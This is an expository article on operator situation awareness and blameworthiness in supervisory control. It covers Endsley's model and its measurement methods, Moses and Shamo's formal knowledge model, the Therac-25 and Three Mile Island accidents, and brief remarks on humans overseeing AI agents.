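# Operator situation awareness and responsibility in supervisory control

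## What supervisors of automated systems do, and why their knowledge matters for blame

In supervisory control, a person called the operator sets goals for an automated system, monitors it while it runs and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, and so do the people who run power stations, oil refineries and factory robots. When such a system causes harm, investigators and courts ask what the operator knew, and often whether the operator should have known more.

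Two bodies of research bear on the answer. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have spent decades examining how operators come to understand an automated process and how they lose track of it. Philosophers, lawyers and logicians have worked on the more general problem of what a person has to know, or be able to know, before blame is fair.

### The operator's five functions

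The standard account of supervisory control comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compares it to managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Under the strict definition, the computer also closes a control loop, measuring the process through its own sensors and continually adjusting it without waiting for the person. A broader definition includes computers that only condense data for the operator or only translate the operator's commands into detailed control actions. The report's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors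 from closing.

Sheridan divided the operator's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. (The 1984 report uses "instructing" for the second; *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a later list that uses "teaching".) Suppose an operator supervises a chemical reactor that gives off heat, and a computer keeps the vessel at 80 degrees by opening and closing a cooling-water valve. Before the batch starts, the operator plans it by deciding on the temperature and the conditions for a shutdown, then teaches the computer by entering those decisions. While the batch runs, the operator monitors the readings and may adjust the target slightly. If something goes wrong, the operator intervenes, for instance by starting a standby pump by hand or stopping the batch. Afterwards, the operator learns from the batch and uses what they learned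 to plan the next one.

These functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, while the operator may take weeks to apply the lessons of one batch to planning another. The division of work between person and machine also varies from plant to plant. In the nuclear power stations that Sheridan and Hennessy discussed, electronic triggers started the main emergency systems in an extreme abnormality. The operators had to take the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

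An operator in this position has only partial knowledge of the system, even in good conditions. Sheridan and Hennessy held that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex, partly autonomous system, and might be unable to take it all in even with access to every relevant fact. They wanted designers to show the operator only what a decision requires, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions such as failures. Not knowing some fact about the machine is therefore an ordinary part of the job and, on its own, weak evidence of fault.

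The five functions also fit the supervision of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, treat configuring and prompting an agent as a form of teaching. In their view, monitoring is the hardest function to do well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Close monitoring also defeats the purpose of handing over the work, so they expect supervision to shift mainly to planning and teaching before a run and learning after it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who already do some of this. They anticipate an agent's failures, configure it in advance against particular mistakes, and revise its plan with it before it starts work. They also watch it in real time and review what it produced. If supervision is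 spread across these stages, what an operator foresaw when setting the limits may matter as much for blame as what the operator noticed in the last minute.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is the usual name for an operator's grasp of what is going on. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation (level 1), understanding what they mean (level 2) and projecting what will happen next (level 3). According to the review *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, Endsley's model has become the dominant framework in fields including aviation, military operations and healthcare.

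Suppose the pump that supplies the cooling water begins to fail. Less water flows at any given valve opening, so the computer opens the valve further to hold the vessel at 80 degrees. In the control room, the temperature reading stays the same while the valve reading climbs from its usual 50 percent to 90.

An operator who sees the 90 has reached level 1. At level 2, the operator understands that the computer is making up for a loss of cooling, so the steady temperature is no longer reassuring. At level 3, the operator expects the vessel to heat up once the valve is fully open, because the computer will have nothing left to adjust. Each step can fail separately. The operator might see the number but attribute it to warm weather, which also makes the valve open wider, or might correctly suspect the pump but wrongly expect it to last until the end of the shift. Whether the operator knew is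 therefore several questions, and proof that they looked at a reading shows only that they reached level 1.

The higher levels depend on more than what the screen shows. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) distinguish the explicit knowledge that an operator takes from the interface at a given moment from "mental model" knowledge, the inferences about the system that the operator carries in the head. A figure of 90 percent means trouble only to someone who knows what the valve normally does and why it would open. Moses and Shamo's standard, which they call adequacy, is that the operator must always be able to tell when the system's current behaviour is bad. It does not require the operator to know every way the system might behave. For simplicity, they assume that the display is good enough for the task, though accidents often give reason to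 doubt this.

An operator who has lost track of a process because automation runs it is "out of the loop". Such an operator is slow to notice a problem, or notices it but cannot work out what has gone wrong or what to do. Tsamados and colleagues cite the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris in 2009. In both accidents, the people in charge could neither identify the cause of the failure nor see how to resolve it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had observed by 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they have to step in. In a laboratory study by Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about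 90 minutes and judged its actions, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between the moments that called for a response. They reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The sample was small and the gaps were much shorter than an uneventful night shift, but the direction of the effect agrees with the older work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI agents now face the same problem, as they approve one request after another and stop paying close attention.

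### Three senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings that accident reports and newspapers easily confuse. An operator is causally responsible for an overheated vessel if something the operator did or didn't do helped cause the overheating. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as checking the cooling system once an hour. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, who write on how people attribute responsibility, describe causal responsibility as backward-looking, because it concerns what a person contributed, and role responsibility as forward-looking, because it concerns what others expect of the person.

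To be blameworthy for something is to be a fitting target of blame for it. *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes blameworthiness as a form of accountability and distinguishes it from responsibility as a role or as a virtue (the sense in which a parent calls a child responsible).

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference between these senses with a case. John, who works at a fitness center, presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. John caused the injury regardless of what he believed, but if he thought the button was a light switch, it is doubtful that he deserves blame. It is less doubtful if he had thrown away his employer's operating booklet without reading it, since learning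 what the buttons do was plausibly part of his role. Duties of this kind are a common reason for blaming operators despite their ignorance.

Some philosophers want a kind of backward-looking responsibility that does not depend on fault. Baum and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an AI agent must answer for what it does, because that person could have taken precautions earlier. But owing an explanation is a lighter burden than deserving blame, and blame depends most clearly on what the person knew.

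### The control condition and the epistemic condition

Philosophers usually set two conditions on blameworthiness. The control condition requires that a person be able to influence the outcome, and the epistemic condition requires that the person have, or be able to have, certain knowledge. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds a version of these conditions at the center of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work on punishment and traces it back at least to Aristotle.

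The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things this knowledge might be about: what one is doing, why it matters morally, what its consequences may be, and what one could do instead. For the control-room operator, these would be that the computer is running the batch on a failing pump, that people could get hurt, that the vessel may overheat, and that a standby pump is available. Philosophers disagree about whether the person must have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, such as a technician scalded by a burst pipe, or only that somebody might be harmed. Many also accept true belief in place of knowledge, so an operator who guessed correctly on poor evidence could not plead ignorance.

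An operator can meet the control condition and fail the epistemic one by having the power to prevent an accident without being aware of any reason to use it. Suppose the switch for the standby pump is within reach on the desk and in working order, and the operator knows how to use it. Pressing it at any time in the past hour would have kept the vessel cool. The operator does not press it, because the temperature has stayed at 80 degrees and the operator has no idea that the main pump is failing. The vessel overheats.

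Conversely, an operator may see exactly what is coming and have no means of stopping it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that to intervene, a human overseer needs both the understanding to recognize that action is necessary and enough causal influence to carry it out. They warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

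Operators may find it hard to separate how much control they had from how much they knew. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others, and they also reported a weaker causal link to the crash and less knowledge. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. The study measured feelings of responsibility in people with nothing at stake, and such feelings don't determine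 whether someone deserves blame. But greying out actions did not change the drone's video or status readings, so the lower reported knowledge is a reason to be cautious about operators' own accounts of what they knew.

### Actual and attainable awareness

An operator's actual awareness is what the operator perceived, understood and expected at the time. Attainable awareness is what the operator could have known then with the displays, training, time and attention available. When an operator did not know something, whether the operator could have known may or may not matter, depending on which kind of awareness one compares with the facts.

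The two often agree. If the operator noticed the valve at 90 percent, worked out why and carried on regardless, the operator cannot plead ignorance. If no screen in the control room shows the valve position, and nothing else points to the pump, the operator neither knew nor could have known. Moses and Shamo give the everyday example of the warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, a driver can conclude at most that the fluid is above the critical level, and cannot tell whether it is leaking.

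The case is harder to judge when the valve reading was on a second screen, one keystroke away, and the operator never opened that screen. The operator had no actual awareness of the failing pump. Attainable awareness might well include it, but the reading being one keystroke away does not prove that. Perhaps nobody had taught the operator what a wide-open valve means, or alarms from three other vessels had filled the previous ten minutes.

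Philosophers disagree about how ignorance affects blame. Some ask what a person actually foresaw, while others ask what was reasonably foreseeable. They also disagree about when ignorance is the person's own fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who starts a take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds an aircraft's control surfaces still while it is parked, is still on. Anyone applying a formal definition of blame faces the same choice, because the result depends on what knowledge they attribute to the person.

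The two kinds of awareness also require different evidence. Investigators have to infer actual awareness from what the operator did and said. To assess attainable awareness, they have to examine the room, the training and the workload, then judge what a person could have understood under those conditions. A plant's log might show that the valve stood at 90 percent at ten past three, and which screen was open. Investigators could not tell from the log what the operator made of the steady temperature, or whether a competent colleague would have thought to look further with the same alarms sounding.

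## How situation awareness is measured and how it fails

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws together 14 systematic reviews, counts 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Researchers often use them to compare displays or training methods across a group of people. An accident inquiry needs to determine one operator's awareness at one moment, which is harder to do with any of the main methods.

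### Questions during a frozen simulation

The tool with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. Researchers first analyse the job to establish what the operator needs to know, and write questions for each of the three levels. The operator works in a simulator. The researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens, and ask their questions. In the reactor example, they might ask how far open the cooling valve is, whether the cooling is getting worse, and whether the vessel will overheat in the next ten minutes. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation, restart it, and repeat the procedure at other moments and with other people.

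SAGAT does not depend on operators' opinions of how much they know. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found that it detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that followed the procedure properly. These results concern differences between groups or conditions, and Endsley was assessing her own technique.

A single freeze gives much less information about a single person. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) asked 18 yes-or-no questions at each freeze, six for each level. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) Someone who guessed every answer would average three out of six and get five or six right about one time in nine. The participants averaged 4.87. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew fewer than four of the six answers on average. Because individual scores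 were noisy, the researchers averaged each one with the scores from the freezes before and after it.

Because the screen is blank, the exercise also tests only what operators have in mind. An operator who did not remember the valve reading, but would have checked it before making any decision, gets no credit. Researchers do not freeze a real plant in the minutes before an accident to question its operators. They can recreate the conditions later and question other operators, but this measures those operators' awareness rather than that of the people involved in the accident.

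### Questions during the task

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while they work, with their displays still visible. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it took. A quick correct answer suggests that the operator either already knew the answer or knew where to look.

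SPAM cannot easily separate those two possibilities. A question about the cooling valve may prompt the operator to look at the reading for the first time. The answer then shows what the operator could find out from that display in a few seconds, which is closer to attainable awareness than to actual awareness. Operators can also put off a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when awareness was worst. In Endsley's meta-analysis, SPAM detected 64 percent of the expected differences. Six of the 15 SPAM studies that checked for side effects found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload, while none of the 11 SAGAT studies that checked found either effect.

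### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easier to administer and does not interrupt the trial. Afterward, participants rate the demands on their attention, the supply of attention they had to give, and their understanding of the situation. The usual overall score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. An operator in a demanding situation can therefore score lower than one who understood an easy situation equally well.

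In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SART with 18 people who monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the one they were watching, from any of eight positions around the car or 14 around the drone. Participants followed events through camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was, or both. Each person completed three trials in each of the six conditions. They rated their awareness lower for the drone than for the car, reporting higher demand and less understanding. They rated it higher with the vest, with or without camera views, than with camera views alone.

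That last result probably doesn't show that participants knew more about the whole scene, since those without screens could see none of it. The vest may have given them the one fact the task required and made them feel well informed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that self-ratings mostly do not correlate with SAGAT scores, and that Endsley thinks they reflect confidence and workload. People who have performed well also tend to rate their awareness higher. After an accident, the same bias would lower an operator's self-rating, and operators cannot report information they never noticed they were missing.

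### Eye movements and other physiological signals

Researchers can use sensors to collect data continuously without asking the operator anything. An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long, and electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Neither records awareness itself, so researchers have to measure it another way, usually with questions, and then look for signal patterns that go with high or low scores.

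Smith and colleagues did this with 31 participants and six kinds of sensor, which also covered heart activity, breathing, sweating and blood oxygen in the brain. For 24 minutes, participants watched dials and warning lights, supervised an autopilot, answered radio calls and managed fuel tanks. The researchers froze the task twelve times to score participants' awareness. They then built statistical models to predict those scores from the sensor signals, and tested the models on held-back data. They reported Q², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

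The basic models reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised these to 0.21, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41. None of 50 models trained on shuffled scores did as well, so the signals carry some information about awareness. But the best model of the total score, which used only EEG and eye tracking, reached 0.48, leaving about half the variation unexplained.

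The test was also easier than the problem an investigator would face. The models were trained on other trials by the same people, and because of the averaging, a held-back score could share answers with scores used in training. Predictions would probably be worse for an operator who was not in the training data. A more basic limit is that eye tracking provides evidence mainly about perception. A recording might usefully show that an operator never looked at the valve reading, but evidence of a look would establish only level 1 awareness.

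### A taxonomy of failures

In 1995, Endsley published a classification of the ways situation awareness fails. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) describes it and reports Endsley's findings on airline accidents. Endsley found a problem with situation awareness in 88 percent of the major airline accidents she examined that were associated with pilot error. Of these problems, 72 percent involved perception, 22 percent comprehension and 6 percent projection.

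The second set comes from Jones and Endsley (1996), who classified reports that pilots and air traffic controllers had submitted voluntarily to NASA. Thirty-three of the incidents involved controllers. Of the controllers' problems, 69 percent were problems with perception, 19 percent with comprehension and 12 percent with projection. The detailed percentages correspond to 48 errors, which the table sorts by type. The last column shows whether the awareness was attainable.

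| Failure | Example from the reactor | Controllers' errors | Could the operator have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data not available | No screen shows the valve position | 6 | No, unless the operator could have asked someone or checked by hand |
| Data hard to detect | The reading is in small, faint type | 2 | Depends how hard it was to see |
| Data not monitored | The operator never opens the second screen | 17 | Depends what else needed attention |
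| Data misperceived | The operator reads 90 as 60 | 2 | Usually, unless the layout invited the mistake |
| Data forgotten | The operator sees the 90, deals with an alarm and forgets it | 6 | Yes at first; later it depends on workload |
| Missing or poor mental model | Nobody taught the operator what a wide-open valve means | 2 | Not at that moment, though perhaps through earlier training |
| Wrong mental model | The operator blames warm weather | 2 | Depends whether anything pointed to the pump |
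| Over-reliance on defaults | The operator assumes that a steady temperature means all is well, as it usually does | 2 | Often, but only with a reason to check |
| Other failures of comprehension | | 3 | Unclear |
| Wrong projection | The operator expects the pump to last until the end of the shift | 6 | Depends how predictable the breakdown was |

Only the first category comes close to settling the matter by itself, and it covers one error in eight. The largest category, data not monitored, is the most ambiguous. Of its 17 errors, nine came from distraction by other tasks, three from high workload, two from lapses of vigilance and three from miscellaneous causes. The category includes both a controller who missed an aircraft while separating two others, and may have had no attention to spare, and one who missed it during an unnecessary conversation, and did have attention to spare. Endsley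 and Rodgers warn that such reports often contain too little information to establish exactly why an error happened, and that voluntary reports are not a representative sample.

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, which applies the same taxonomy to incidents from a hospital reporting system, notes that mental models develop with experience. Inexperience can therefore contribute to errors of comprehension and projection. A new anaesthetist may see every relevant number but be unable to interpret the pattern. If anyone is at fault, it may be for an earlier decision, either by whoever left the anaesthetist in charge or by the anaesthetist, who accepted a task beyond their training.

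The answers in the table also depend on how "attainable" awareness is defined. In a commentary for the 1995 proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, edited by Garland and Endsley, Charles Billings discussed Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly. Billings described attainable awareness as that of a perfect observer who has absorbed all the available information. By that standard, the controller with no attention to spare could have known about the missed aircraft, because a perfect observer never runs out of attention. A standard that accounts for time, training and workload is lower, and fairer for judging a person.

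Billings used the higher benchmark, the ideal, differently. He argued that if expert operators consistently fall short of it, the system presents information badly or their training is inadequate. If even a perfect observer would fall short, the needed information is often missing from the system, sometimes because a designer left it out. On this reasoning, a failure that many competent operators share is evidence first about the equipment and training, and only then about any individual operator.

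### Automation and the loss of awareness

Automation changes what operators can be expected to keep track of. By the mid-1990s, researchers had some experimental indication that it reduces their situation awareness. Endsley and Rodgers worried that automation might turn air traffic controllers into monitors of machine-controlled traffic, and they cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) on the out-of-the-loop problem.

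For their own study, they used recordings of 14 incidents in which a controller had let aircraft get closer than the rules allowed. Twenty working controllers watched re-creations of the ten minutes before each loss of separation, with the original radar picture and radio traffic. The researchers stopped the replay two minutes before the error and again when it occurred. Each time, they blanked the screen and gave the controllers a map with no aircraft on it. The controllers had to mark every aircraft they knew of and report details such as its altitude, heading and whether it was about to come too close to another.

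How much the controllers could report was related to the number of aircraft and to how heavy the workload felt. When busy, they appeared to pay less attention to some aircraft and some details to keep track of more important ones, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. The study is weaker evidence about automation because all the participants watched passively, so the results cannot show how much more they would have known if they had been directing the traffic themselves.

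Later research produced a broader claim, which Christopher Wickens named the lumberjack effect. It holds that the more work automation does, the better performance is in routine conditions and the worse it is when the automation fails. The name refers to taller trees falling harder. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. Some criticized it after they did not find it in their own study, and Endsley replied that the study's methods could not support their conclusion.

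*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, examined seven factors and found that the type of task was most strongly associated with awareness. Automated displays can improve awareness if they present information clearly. The evidence supports treating reduced awareness as a known hazard of automating work, but not assuming that every automated system causes it. It also gives a reason to judge operators against competent colleagues using the same automation, since people doing the job by hand may find it easier to stay informed.

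### The objection from hindsight

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) that "loss of situation awareness" should not be used to explain accidents, because the phrase describes only the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. After an accident, anyone can pick out the few facts that would have prevented it and point out that the operator missed them.

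Dekker also considers the explanation circular. In an example he borrows from John Flach, complacency explains why an operator lost awareness, and the loss of awareness is the evidence of complacency. Billings made a similar point in 1995, warning against using situation awareness to explain human error.

Dekker's main concern is what happens to the people involved. He describes a criminal trial in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. In another case, a coroner found that the crew of an American fighter jet had lost awareness when they bombed the wrong place in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers. Dekker also imagines a doctor under cross-examination who agrees that accurate situation awareness is essential to good treatment, then has to admit not knowing that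 a combination of drugs had harmed the patient 18 years earlier, in another state. That admission is enough for counsel, who treats ideal awareness as a duty without asking whether the doctor could have found the old record.

Dekker's criticism is narrower than it may sound. He does not dispute that flight crews should learn techniques for maintaining awareness, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Human and other factors*.

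Dekker and others had made an earlier version of this criticism, calling situation awareness a "folk model" without scientific standing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept, that researchers can measure it separately from performance, and that claims about it can be proved wrong. According to *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), Endsley replied to the 2015 article that the concept helps designers find and correct faults in a system, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. Other researchers in the same debate kept the concept but applied it to whole systems of people and equipment.

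The dispute has continued over the statistics linking awareness to performance. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined Endsley's meta-analysis, which had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, giving a mean of about 0.46. Including all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers lowered the figure to 0.29. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) rejects this criticism and treats the folk-model objection as debunked. The 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies again found a moderate positive association.

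The lower correlation, 0.29, means that differences in awareness account for about 8 percent of the variation in performance. If awareness were just another name for good performance, the two would match almost perfectly. The concept is therefore not circular in experiments, where researchers can find people who knew little and did well, or knew a lot and did badly. But the weak correlation also makes it unsafe to infer from an accident that the operator had lost awareness. Dekker's charge of circularity holds where the accident is the only evidence.

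Endsley is right that the concept doesn't imply blame, but prosecutors have used it to assign blame. An investigator can avoid circular reasoning by replacing "lost situation awareness" with a more specific claim, for example that the operator did not know the valve was at 90 percent because the reading was on a screen they had not opened. That claim can be checked against other evidence, and it leaves open whether the operator had any reason to open the screen.

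## What a display makes it possible to know

Sometimes an operator misses a fact because nothing in the control room reveals it. Moses and Shamo built a mathematical model for proving this about a particular machine, by showing that a safe situation and a dangerous one would give the operator the same information. They adapted it from a theory of knowledge that computer scientists, including Moses, had developed largely for systems of communicating computers. The model sets a limit on what an operator can know, because attention and skill cannot extract information that a display does not contain, but it cannot establish what any individual noticed.

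### Indistinguishable states

In the model, the operator, the machine and the environment each have a local state at every moment, which is all the information available to them then. The operator's local state is mainly what the interface shows. The three local states together make up the global state. A run is a history of the system, with a global state for each moment, and the modeller specifies which runs are possible.

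The operator cannot distinguish two states if everything available to the operator is the same in both. The operator knows a fact φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every state that the operator cannot distinguish from the real one.

Suppose the control room for the chemical reactor displays only the vessel's temperature, and it reads 80 degrees. The reading would be the same whether the pump was healthy or was failing while the computer masked the effect, so the operator knows the temperature but not whether the pump is healthy. A second reading would show whether the cooling valve was open the usual 50 percent or a worrying 90. Even then, the operator would need an outdoor thermometer or a flow meter to rule out hot weather as the cause. Each useful instrument reduces the set of possibilities consistent with what the operator sees, and formal definitions of blame start from that set.

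This definition assumes far more reasoning than people can do. It implies that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, however long the derivation. Logicians call this property logical omniscience. Moses and Shamo cite the computer scientist Kurt Konolige's remark that, with unlimited reasoning, a chess player would know the result of the game after the first move. By the same standard, an operator with forty readings already knows whatever an engineer could calculate from them in a week. The definition also rules out false knowledge, because the real state is always among the possibilities. Moses and Shamo therefore needed a different definition to describe operators whom a display had misled.

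### A limited reasoner

Their replacement, which they call bounded knowledge and write K̂φ, works out what an operator would conclude from a display in three steps:

1. The operator takes in the facts on the display. In the reactor example, these are that the valve is 90 percent open and that it is 10 degrees outside.
2. The operator adds whatever is obvious at a glance, such as that the valve is much further open than usual and that the day is cool.
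3. The operator applies a fixed list of deductions learned in training. One of them might be that a wide-open valve on a cool day means that the cooling is failing.

If the functions f, a and d stand for the three steps, the operator in local state l ends up with the conclusions d(a(f(l))).

The third step happens only once, so its conclusions cannot feed further deductions. Suppose the operator has also learned that failing cooling leads to overheating. In this model, the operator would conclude that the cooling is failing but would not expect the vessel to overheat, unless training had linked the valve reading directly to overheating. Real operators can often manage two steps. Moses and Shamo chose the strict limit because control decisions have to be quick. They leave open how many separate deductions a person can make at once.

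Bounded knowledge can be false. A sensor may be wrong, or an instructor may have taught a rule that usually works and sometimes doesn't.

### Soundness and adequacy

Moses and Shamo set two standards for an operator's bounded knowledge. This knowledge is sound if the facts from the first two steps are true whenever the operator would accept them and every deduction on the list holds in every state the system can reach. Everything the operator concludes is then true (K̂φ ⇒ φ).

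Let *bad* stand for "the system's current behaviour is not acceptable". The operator's knowledge is adequate if it is sound and the operator recognizes every bad state as bad: *bad* ⇒ K̂*bad*. Without soundness, the knowledge of an operator who always believed something was wrong would count as adequate.

They illustrate a failure of adequacy with an aircraft whose designer, to save money, fitted a single landing gear indicator that shows only whether the wheels are up. Wheels that are not up may be locked in place for landing or still on their way down. A pilot who treats "not up" as safe will therefore sometimes be wrong, but treating it as unsafe would rule out every landing.

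If the operator's bounded knowledge is sound, then K̂φ ⇒ Kφ (Theorem 1), meaning that the perfect reasoner knows everything the limited reasoner knows. This follows because the operator's conclusions depend only on the local state, so an operator who concludes φ in one state would also conclude it in every state indistinguishable from it. Soundness guarantees that φ is true in all of those states, which is the definition of Kφ.

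Corollary 2 is the contrapositive of the same result: ¬Kφ ⇒ ¬K̂φ. If a perfect reasoner could not know φ from this information, no operator with sound knowledge could know it either. To prove that a design is defective, an analyst need only find one bad state that is indistinguishable from an acceptable one. Better training would not help, because an operator following any rule that called for an alarm in the bad state would also raise it in the acceptable one. Nor would closer attention, since the perfect reasoner already takes in everything available. An operator might still guess correctly, or be cautious for some other reason, but could not know that the state was bad.

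Proof that a display gave too little information even for a perfect reasoner can support an operator's claim that their ignorance was unavoidable. The lack of such a proof is poor evidence against the operator, because a trained person may be unable to use information that would be enough for a perfect reasoner.

The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the local state. If the valve reading is on a second screen that the operator has not opened, the operator cannot distinguish a healthy pump from a failing one until they open that screen. Before concluding that nobody could have known, the analyst should also check whether the operator could have done something to tell the two apart.

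### The Therac-25

Moses and Shamo tested their model on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons, or direct a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains that if the target or the magnets that spread the beam were out of position, a concentrated beam would hit the patient.

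In two of the accidents, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator finished entering the treatment data and then went back to correct it. According to lecture slides from the Hebrew University, the operator typed X for X-rays, changed it to E for electrons, returned to the command line and switched on the beam, all within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets for the first entry and did not register a correction made during that time, even though the screen showed the corrected value.

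In the model, the operator's local state includes only whether the original or corrected data are complete and whether the machine is not ready, ready or treating. Moses and Shamo compare two runs in which the operator takes the same actions.

| Stage | Normal run | Overdose run | Screen in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator corrects the data | Machine processes the correction | Machine misses the correction | Corrected data complete |
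| Operator checks the status | Machine is ready for the right treatment | Machine is ready for the wrong treatment | Ready |
| Operator starts treatment | Patient gets the intended dose | Patient gets an overdose | Treating |

At the last stage, the overdose run is in a bad state that the operator cannot distinguish from an acceptable one. By Corollary 2, no operator could have had adequate knowledge of the machine as modeled. Soundness also fails, because the display showed "ready" when the machine was not ready, and the operator could not tell.

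The model omits the fact that the real operators could remember having just made a quick correction. If the local state included that memory, the proof would fail, because someone who fully understood the software could have identified the danger. But operators would have needed to know that quick corrections were dangerous, and nobody was in a position to teach them that. According to Hackaday, the manufacturer ran repeated tests after an earlier overdose, failed to reproduce the fault and attributed it to a temporary failure of the position switches. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* credits the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, with much of what people later learned about the Tyler accidents. The operators' ignorance still looks unavoidable, though the argument now rests partly on the history of the case.

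The model also leaves out an error message. In both Tyler accidents the console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not mention and the operator had not been trained to interpret. The message appeared after the beam had started, too late to prevent the first exposure, but it could have been a reason not to continue. According to the Hebrew University slides, an operator might have continued anyway because such errors could occur up to 40 times a day, a single key resumed the treatment, and operators had come to think that the errors did not endanger patients. In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist lists the obscure message among the causes, along with the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting that something was very wrong.

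Moses and Shamo propose changing the display so that any correction turns the "ready" indicator red and blocks treatment until the machine has processed the new data. The two runs would then look different before the beam came on, and Moses and Shamo prove that an operator could have sound and adequate knowledge of the modified machine. The fix works only if the operator's keystroke triggers the red light directly, because an indicator controlled by the part of the software that missed the correction would have kept showing "ready".

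A designer can also make safety depend less on what the operator knows. Leveson notes in *Safeware* that the earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25, which relied more on software.

### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a lamp misled the operators about whether a valve was closed, but other instruments gave them some chance of discovering that it was open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at about four in the morning on 28 March, and the reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened, as designed, to let out the excess pressure. It should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

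At Three Mile Island, a lamp on the control panel showed that the electric power holding a valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a position indicator for the valve among the root causes and adds that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute.

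The lamp at Three Mile Island worked correctly. In Moses and Shamo's terms, it displayed a true fact, that the power was off, from which it was falsely deduced that the valve was shut. On the Therac-25, the displayed fact was itself false. An operator at Three Mile Island could in principle have corrected the mistake by learning what the lamp measured, but still could not have distinguished a shut valve from a stuck one by the lamp alone.

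Several other instruments responded to the escaping water.

| Evidence | What it indicated | How the crew interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
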